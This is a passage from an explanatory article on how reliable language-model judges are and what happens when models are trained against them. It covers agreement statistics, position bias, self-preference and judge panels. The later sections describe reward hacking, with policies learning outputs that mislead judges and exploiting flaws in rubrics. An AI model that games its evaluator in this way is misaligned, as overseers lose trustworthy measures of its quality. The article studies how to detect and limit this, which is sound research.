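Chance therefore explains only about 8 of the 34 points. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

Suppose people prefer A in 40% of pairs, prefer B in 40% and call the other 20% ties. A judge never calls a tie, picks A and B equally often, and agrees with people on 85% of the pairs where they had a preference. Over all pairs, it agrees with people 68% of the time. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.47. Without the ties, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. The example is invented, but its agreement and kappa are close to the real ones. Ties account for more of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.47 than the correction for chance does.

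The RewardBench results support this explanation. The benchmark has no ties, and Norman and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, so the two labels are about equally common. Gemini's agreement of 95.6% should then give a kappa of 0.91, which is close to the reported 0.898.

Whether the low kappa on MT-Bench matters depends on what the judge is used for. A developer choosing between two drafts loses little if the judge picks a winner when people find the drafts equally good. But a developer testing whether a new chatbot is better than the old one needs a judge that can return a tie.

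Agreement on MT-Bench is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it can be achieved without assessing the content of the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers and matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. That figure is a better baseline than chance for judging whether 85% agreement is high.

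### Consistent verdicts that depend on position

A judge can give the same verdict every time because it keeps making the same mistake. For example, if a judge always picks the first answer, a developer who repeats each comparison in the same order will get the same verdicts, even though they don't depend on what the answers say.

Qwen 3 8B comes closest to this among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. It had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, where 1 means that repeated runs agree perfectly. It also had the largest position bias, at 0.192.

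| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Position bias | Verdict changes when the order does: MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The paper defines position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50% when each pair is shown in both orders. A bias of 0.192 would then mean that one position won 69% of comparisons. But Qwen changed its verdict on only 18.9% of pairs when the order changed, so even if every change favoured the same position, that position would win only about 59%. The reported figure may be the difference between the two positions' shares, roughly 60% against 40%. A 60% share is still enough to make one of two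 equally good chatbots look clearly better if its answers always come first.

The order of the answers can affect a judge's verdicts even when its average position bias is low. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often as Qwen did, but some changes favoured the first answer and others the second, so they nearly cancelled out in the average. Some were also random, since Minimax was the least consistent judge across identical runs. A developer should therefore count the changed verdicts as well as measure the average bias, and compare that count with the number of changes between identical runs.

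The order of the answers often affects verdicts more when the questions are harder. Llama's verdicts changed with the order three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged JudgeBench much more accurately, changed its verdicts slightly less often there than on MT-Bench. Position seems to matter most when a judge can't tell which answer is right.

The order of the answers in the prompt can also affect the verdict. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes the bias but doubles the number of judge calls, and when the verdict changes, the developer still doesn't know which answer was better.

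### Edits that should change the verdict

Tests of position and formatting check whether a judge ignores irrelevant changes. Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges respond to relevant ones. They edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or layout. Others, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins, changed the correct verdict, according to human annotators.

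The researchers set each judge's pass mark so that the judge ignored at least 90% of harmless edits. The judges then kept their verdict after an average of 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They caught edits that made a claim cover more situations about 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it sound more certain.

Both numbers are necessary because a judge that approves every claim ignores all harmless edits, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit catches every harmful one. The result shows that a judge can pass every test for bias while missing most of the changes it is supposed to detect. It comes from a narrow task with small edits, so the two-thirds miss rate may not hold for other faults.

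### Can a judge grade a question it can't answer?

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether judges can recognise a correct answer that they couldn't have produced. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

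Five of the six models then served as judges. Experts had also marked the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows the judges' kappa with the experts when the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
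|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. The questions it got wrong were probably also harder to judge, but difficulty alone can't explain the drop, since an expert's reference brought kappa back to 0.83. GPT-4o could compare two answers with a correct one, but on these questions it couldn't produce the correct one itself.

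The same pattern appeared when the judge scored answers one at a time. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with an expert's reference.

The reference answer given to a judge has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, judges reached a kappa of 0.61 with GPT-4o's expert-verified answers, 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference. Deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21. This is a practical risk, because 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

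The judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer more of these questions. But people often need help evaluating a model on questions that are hard for current models, which is where a judge of similar ability is least reliable. An expert can write a reference answer for the accounting treatment of a lease, but references don't solve the problem for open-ended work such as a story about a lighthouse, which has no correct version.

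### Why judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better, just as longer answers may be.

Krumdick and colleagues avoided this difficulty by looking only at answers the experts had marked. With every kind of reference, the judges were on average more likely to pass their own wrong answers than other models'. The gap was especially large when a judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and smaller when it had an expert's reference.

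A judge may recognise and prefer its own style, and it may also repeat its own mistakes. A model that miscalculates a lease payment when answering will probably miscalculate it again when judging, and so rate its earlier answer as correct. The effect of references suggests that repeated mistakes explain a good part of the gap, although the experiment can't rule out a preference for style.

Using a judge from another company reduces the risk of favouritism but may not remove it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cites research showing that a judge can also favour models related to it. Companies often train models on one another's outputs, so a judge from another company may still be related to the model it scores.

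### Can models predict what researchers prefer?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on a task with no answer key. Ten researchers scored 135 AI safety research proposals, generated with Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, preferred the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. The authors estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

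With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 points, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would typically score about 60% by luck, though the researchers averaged each model's results over both orders of the proposals, which makes a lucky score this high less likely. The effect of longer reasoning is better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill than the 60% alone. With longer reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it compared proposals in pairs, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. None of the four other models whose reasoning the researchers varied improved in both settings.

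The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. But that calculation treats the pairs as independent, even though they come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. The test is too small to rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score, about 41%, is also within the range that guessing could produce.

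A model could also score below chance because it gives weight to something that the experts don't. Baig and colleagues gave models the question that had prompted each proposal and told them not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

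### What is a correct verdict when experts disagree?

The 77% estimate applies only to pairs that the researchers who built *TASTE* had selected for clear preferences. Without selection for confidence, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before discussion. A judge that agreed with one researcher on 53% of those pairs would therefore do as well as another researcher, but only about as well as chance.

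Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. These cases have a correct verdict, and discussion can help people reach it. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment could settle the disagreement. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality, or combined them differently, and no experiment would settle which weights to use.

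The developer has to decide whether the judge should predict the considered opinion of a particular group, which has to be tested against that group's labels, or what will work, which has to be tested against results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results by having models design experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate model carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computation. Its predecessor, Opus 5, scored near chance on *TASTE*. The two tests measure different skills in different models, but together they give developers reason not to treat disagreement with experts as proof of bad judgement.

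The time experts have to judge each proposal also matters. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts initially had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. If a model judge disagrees with an opinion formed in six minutes, it may be wrong, or its verdict may reflect something the expert would have seen in an hour.

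When experts disagree about values, a single label hides the disagreement, as the discussion of rating indeterminacy showed. A test can instead record the range of ratings that experts accept and count the judge as wrong only when its rating falls outside that range. The drawback is that this standard is easier to meet. For example, a judge that always gives a 6 might pass on every story with an accepted range of 5 to 7.

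*rTaste* (2026), another test of research judgement, cites evidence that models asked whether a proposal is sound are strongly biased towards approval. Even without agreed scores, a developer can detect this bias by giving the judge proposals that every expert would reject for a fatal flaw.

### Why a panel of judges adds little

Judges tend to make mistakes on the same answers, so a majority vote corrects fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent errors, three judges that are each right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time as a panel, and five would be right 84% of the time.

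In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors are correlated using ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always fail together. When a panel sampled the same judge repeatedly, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

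To predict a panel's accuracy, the researchers assumed that the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item. Some items are easy for the judge and others mislead it nearly every time. They described this chance with a beta distribution, whose two parameters are

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1),

where p is the accuracy of a single vote. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, a panel of three is right 70.4% of the time and a panel of five 70.6%. The extra four votes add less than one point. On LLMBar, this method typically missed the panels' actual accuracy by 0.8 points, while the calculation for independent errors missed it by 7.8.

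Panels of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took the median verdict of three stronger language models on 83 cases where one judge had been confidently wrong. The median repeated the same wrong answer in 82 of them. When so many judges contradict a label, the label itself may be wrong, so a person should check these cases before blaming the judges. But none of the study's median panels was clearly more accurate than its best single judge on any test.

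Panels of judges can still cancel a bias that only one member has, and their disagreements can show which answers a person should read. Agreement is less informative because every judge may miss the same error. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels that approve false claims for this reason, and sends risky approvals to a further check against evidence.

### A newer judge is not an interchangeable part

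Replacing a judge can change the scores even if the answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and releases of MiniMax on four sets of human-labelled answers. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion one raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. It also raised accuracy on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, but no other change from one model to the next made a statistically reliable difference. On PandaLM, another set, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). No judge was best on all four sets.

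Two equally accurate judges can give different verdicts. If each is right on 80% of pairs and their errors never overlap, they disagree on 40% of the pairs. Replacing one judge with the other could therefore raise or lower a chatbot's score even though neither judge is more accurate.

Measuring accuracy can also miss a serious fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* compared fixed versions of models from the same family and found one, Mistral 3.2, whose scoring collapsed while its written reasons remained intact. Someone who read a few explanations would have thought the judge was working.

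The program around the judge can change too. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points when two judges debated their verdicts. But the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. The researchers therefore don't attribute the improvement to the debate.

### A procedure for checking a judge

These results suggest the following checks before a developer relies on a judge, here for choosing between two answers:

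1. **Collect human labels on the real task.** Have two suitable people compare the answers in about 200 randomly chosen pairs. If the judge agrees with a person on 75% of them, the margin of error is about ±6 points. The agreement between the two people shows how much better the judge could be. Report kappa, and state what happened to the ties.
2. **Swap the order.** Run every pair both ways. Report how often the verdict changes and whether the changes favour one position.
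3. **Repeat the runs.** Run each order three times with the same settings, without reusing stored responses. This shows how many of the changed verdicts are random. With 200 pairs, the second and third checks together take 1,200 calls.
4. **Pad some answers and damage others.** Lengthen an answer without adding content, and the judge should not prefer it. Delete a necessary step, reverse a conclusion or make a claim too certain, and the judge should prefer the original. A person should confirm that each edit has the intended effect.
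5. **Test the judge on its own answers.** Compare its verdicts with people's on pairs that include its own or a related model's work. If the task has right answers, give the judge verified references.
6. **Repeat all of this after any change** to the model, the prompt or the program that reads the verdicts. Keep the raw responses and count those that the program couldn't read.

The last check can reuse the same human labels. Suppose a new judge corrects 20 of the old judge's errors on the 200 pairs but makes 12 new errors. Its accuracy is four points higher, but a split of 20 to 12 could easily be due to chance. The developer would have no good evidence that the new judge is better, and would know that at least 32 verdicts had changed.

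For single-answer scoring, the developer can skip the test with the answers in swapped order and compare the judge's average with people's at each score. A pass rate also needs to be corrected for the judge's error rates on good and bad answers, as described earlier.

Norman and colleagues propose a protocol that includes kappa, swapped order and at least three repeated runs. It also requires two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels, and a check for position bias whenever test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95. The protocol takes little work because the benchmarks already have labels. But it doesn't test the judge on damaged answers or check for self-preference, and two public benchmarks can't show how a judge will do on a company's own medical summaries or lighthouse stories. Its limit of 0.10 for position bias is also generous, because by the paper's definition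 it allows one position to win 60% of comparisons.

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source library, automates part of checking a judge by generating altered answers and testing whether the judge's verdicts respond as they should. A person still has to review the alterations, because a model asked to make an answer wrong can leave it correct.

Google published guidance in October 2026 with a three-part method for auditing judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the guidance warns about length, order, grammar and formatting, and about judges that favour related models or miss incorrect and unsafe outputs. If one answer in 500 is unsafe, a random sample of 200 will probably include none, and a judge that approves everything will then look perfect on safety. The developer therefore has to add known unsafe answers to the test and separately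 report the share that the judge catches.

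## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge?

When a model is trained to please a judge, the judge's scores usually keep rising, but the quality of the model's answers often improves at first and then falls. A judge accurate enough to measure a model can still be unsafe to train against, because training steers the model toward the answers that the judge overrates. A judging error that affects one answer in a hundred hardly changes an average score, but training can make the model produce such answers routinely.

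Suppose 99% of a policy's answers deserve a 6 and get a 6. The other 1% deserve a 2, but they share a flaw that leads the judge to give them a 9. Developers often train with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under that penalty, the best policy gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/τ), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1, where r is the judge's score and τ is the strength of the penalty.

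| Training | Flawed answers | Judge's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Strong penalty (τ = 1) | 17% | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Weaker penalty (τ = 0.5) | 80% | 8.4 | 2.8 |

Before training, the judge's average score is within 0.1 points of the average human score. After training with the weaker penalty, it is more than five points too high. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness. The judge picks a flawed answer 8% of the time when choosing from eight drafts and 63% of the time when choosing from a hundred.

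### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with reward models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the gold model rose and then fell, even as their scores from the smaller models kept rising.

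They described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The α term describes the early gain, and the β term describes how quickly the small model's errors undo it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

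Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the small reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout its training data, but the policy can write answers far longer than any in that data. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, though less than expected.

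*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimization in these methods.

More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the possible gain in true quality is at most

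σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the labels by only 38%. Their experiments with reward models fitted the predicted pattern closely.

The rise and fall also occurs with prompted judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

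### High agreement, bad training

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used a similar design to compare judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was the "gold-standard" judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scored examples to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, then received a reward for matching its scores.

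The researchers trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges. They used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with the judge's probability-weighted score as the reward. The gold-standard judge also scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually reached the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell sharply. Larger judges produced a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Policies trained with the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored highly with both the training judge and the gold-standard judge.

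One of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. That score put it slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. But when the researchers read 100 examples, they found that the policy had won with outputs that misled the judges.

For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set and what happened in training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it also accounts for how far apart two scores are.

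| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fell sharply |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell sharply |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Stayed high |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Stayed high |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell sharply |

Agreement on the test set did not predict training results. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that failed, and training with two judges whose agreement was almost equal (85.9 and 86.0) gave opposite results. The test answers came from other models, so the test didn't measure how a judge would score the unusual answers that a policy finds after hundreds of training steps.

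The training judge, the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1 all wrongly rated the Llama policy highly, so their agreement was not evidence of quality. They were less independent than they seem, because the training judge was trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and OpenAI made both the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's prompt to target the problem didn't fix it. Pairwise comparison didn't fix it either. A policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge also won over 90% of the creative-writing comparisons by misleading GPT-4.1.

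The other two policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard-V2, so this failure isn't inevitable. But the study has no human ratings of the policies, and its "stayed high" results reflect only gpt-oss-120b's ratings.

### Which errors does training find?

Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy sometimes produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply three numbers to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first:

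exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts.

Suppose each training step produces 256 answers. A flaw that appears in 1% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. A flaw that appears in 4% and gets past the judge 25% of the time is rewarded about 2.6 times per step, so the policy will probably learn the second flaw first, even though the judge catches it more often.

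The researchers tested this on maths problems, with judges that compared each answer with a reference. In all 12 main training runs where a policy exploited the judge, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The researchers also compared two related judges using the same starting policies. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

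The flaws were extremely rare in the original policy, so the researchers planted them through fine-tuning. Without this fine-tuning, no policy exploited its judge within 300 steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. In their version of GRPO, if the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each gets 0.54. A flawed answer that the judge accepts therefore gets the largest advantage when the policy rarely solves the problem correctly.

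In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how these errors accumulate when a judge checks answers against written criteria. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met but that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
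|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two thirds of the improvements it newly credited were false. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but they were of the same kinds. For example, both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion.

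Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward the wrong answer if the criteria are incomplete or poorly weighted. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a program adds up the scores for each criterion, an answer can miss a critical one and recover the lost reward by meeting several easy ones. A medical answer that gives a dangerous dose could offset that error with a clear layout and a polite tone. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges given the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

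### Can an accurate judge teach too slowly?

A reward can also fail by separating the policy's answers too little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Here, the variance measures how much rewards differ among the answers the policy is likely to write to the same prompt. Halving the gaps between those rewards cuts the variance to a quarter and raises the minimum training time by a factor of about 1.6. Training can therefore be slow even when the reward ranks every answer correctly.

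In one experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several rewards, all put on the same overall scale. A high-quality reward model supplied the "true" reward. The researchers also made a version of this reward that kept the answers in the same order but narrowed the gaps between their scores.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
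|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with narrower gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with narrower gaps raised true quality more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the imperfect rewards stopped helping sooner than the true reward did, and true quality could then decline. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

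Compressed scores are a problem when they don't separate the answers that the policy actually writes. A judge that gives nonsense a 1 and every sensible story an 8 uses much of the scale, but its scores provide little training signal for a policy that already writes sensible stories. GRPO's rescaling enlarges small gaps between scores, along with any noise, but it can't recover differences that the judge has rounded away. Probability-weighted scores recover some of those differences, which is why Liu and colleagues used them as the reward.

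The table also shows why a developer should test a judge on the policy's own answers. Of the two reward models, the one that was more accurate on other models' answers was less accurate on the answers it scored during the policy's training.

### Do answers get longer during training?

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), Weng, Bi and colleagues trained models on open-ended tasks with three kinds of reward. The models' answers grew longer with all three.

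| Model | Reward | Average tokens before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reward model | 3,792 | 4,207 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | Judge with written criteria | 3,792 | 4,125 | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Judge giving one overall score | 3,792 | 4,248 | 12% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Reward model | 6,571 | 7,199 | 10% |

These counts include the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, so they don't show how much longer the answers themselves became.

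The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. Several of the newer models they tested penalised wordy answers, so training against some reward models could shorten answers instead.

Much of the length was unnecessary, at least as measured by the judges' scores. Weng and colleagues' method cut answers by about 30% and kept 98–102% of the gain in average benchmark scores, which came mostly from judged tasks. The method calculates each answer's advantage from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to shorter answers whose advantage is already positive.

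Adding the bonus to the reward can mislead training when scores are close together. Suppose four answers score 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2, averaging 8.05. If the second gets a bonus of 0.3 for being short, the average rises to 8.125. The third answer's 8.1 was above average but is now below it, so training discourages that answer even though its own reward hasn't changed. Applying an earlier length-control method to stored answers reversed the direction of 11.7% of advantages with graded rewards, but only 0.3% when the researchers reduced the rewards to pass or fail.

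That earlier method comes from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which found that multiplying the reward by a length factor did less harm than subtracting a penalty. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, the method kept only 70–76% of the gain at about the same length.

Besides affecting length, training with the reward model lowered both models' scores for following instructions that a program can check. GLM's score fell from 53.0 to 40.1, while its judged creative-writing score rose from 47.5 to 80.6. Qwen's instruction-following score fell with the reward model but rose with both kinds of judge. Testing on a few checkable tasks can therefore reveal damage that a rising judge score doesn't show.

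### Which safeguards work?

The best-supported way to detect reward hacking is to have a held-out judge from another model family score the policy regularly. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the held-out judge, Sonnet, cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but it only had to score a sample every 20 steps. If the held-out judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise, a constant difference in harshness can't explain it. But a held-out judge won't detect the hacking if the policy's outputs mislead it too, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

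People therefore also need to read some outputs. If a tenth of a policy's answers have an obvious fault, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Reading is slow and readers can miss subtle faults, but they found what three judges had missed.

Early stopping can preserve much of the benefit of training if the developer knows when to stop. The training judge's score doesn't show when, because it peaked at or very near the end in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the criteria in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without them. This gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in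 Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that researchers can test whether such warnings come in time.

Penalising KL divergence is less reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent the collapse with non-reasoning judges.

Yang and colleagues varied the training target by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. On science questions, dropping half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have gained more than twice as much.

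Reference answers and written criteria make judges more accurate but not safe to train against. Policies still exploited the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, even though those judges had reference answers. Written criteria raised the agreement of Liu and colleagues' 14B judge but did not prevent the collapse.

Another option is to update the judge with new labels on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. By that formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. They derived the formula from their curve but didn't test it.

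Damani and colleagues tested a reward that changes during training. In their bug-fixing experiment, the second reward came from a discriminator, a model they repeatedly retrained to tell human-written outputs from the policy's. They multiplied this reward by the one for passing the check, so an output that looks human but fails the check gets no reward. An output that passes in a way no person would use gets little, and if the policy repeats the same trick, the discriminator can learn to recognise it. On a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, the combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while training on the checker alone taught the policy to exploit the fault.

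For stories, a judge compared the policy's story with a human one in place of the check. The policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as measured by GPT-5.5, which was not the training judge. The stories were also more varied than those from training on the judge alone. The method needs thousands of human examples, and 22% is still far below 50%, the rate at which the judge would choose the policy's stories as often as human ones.
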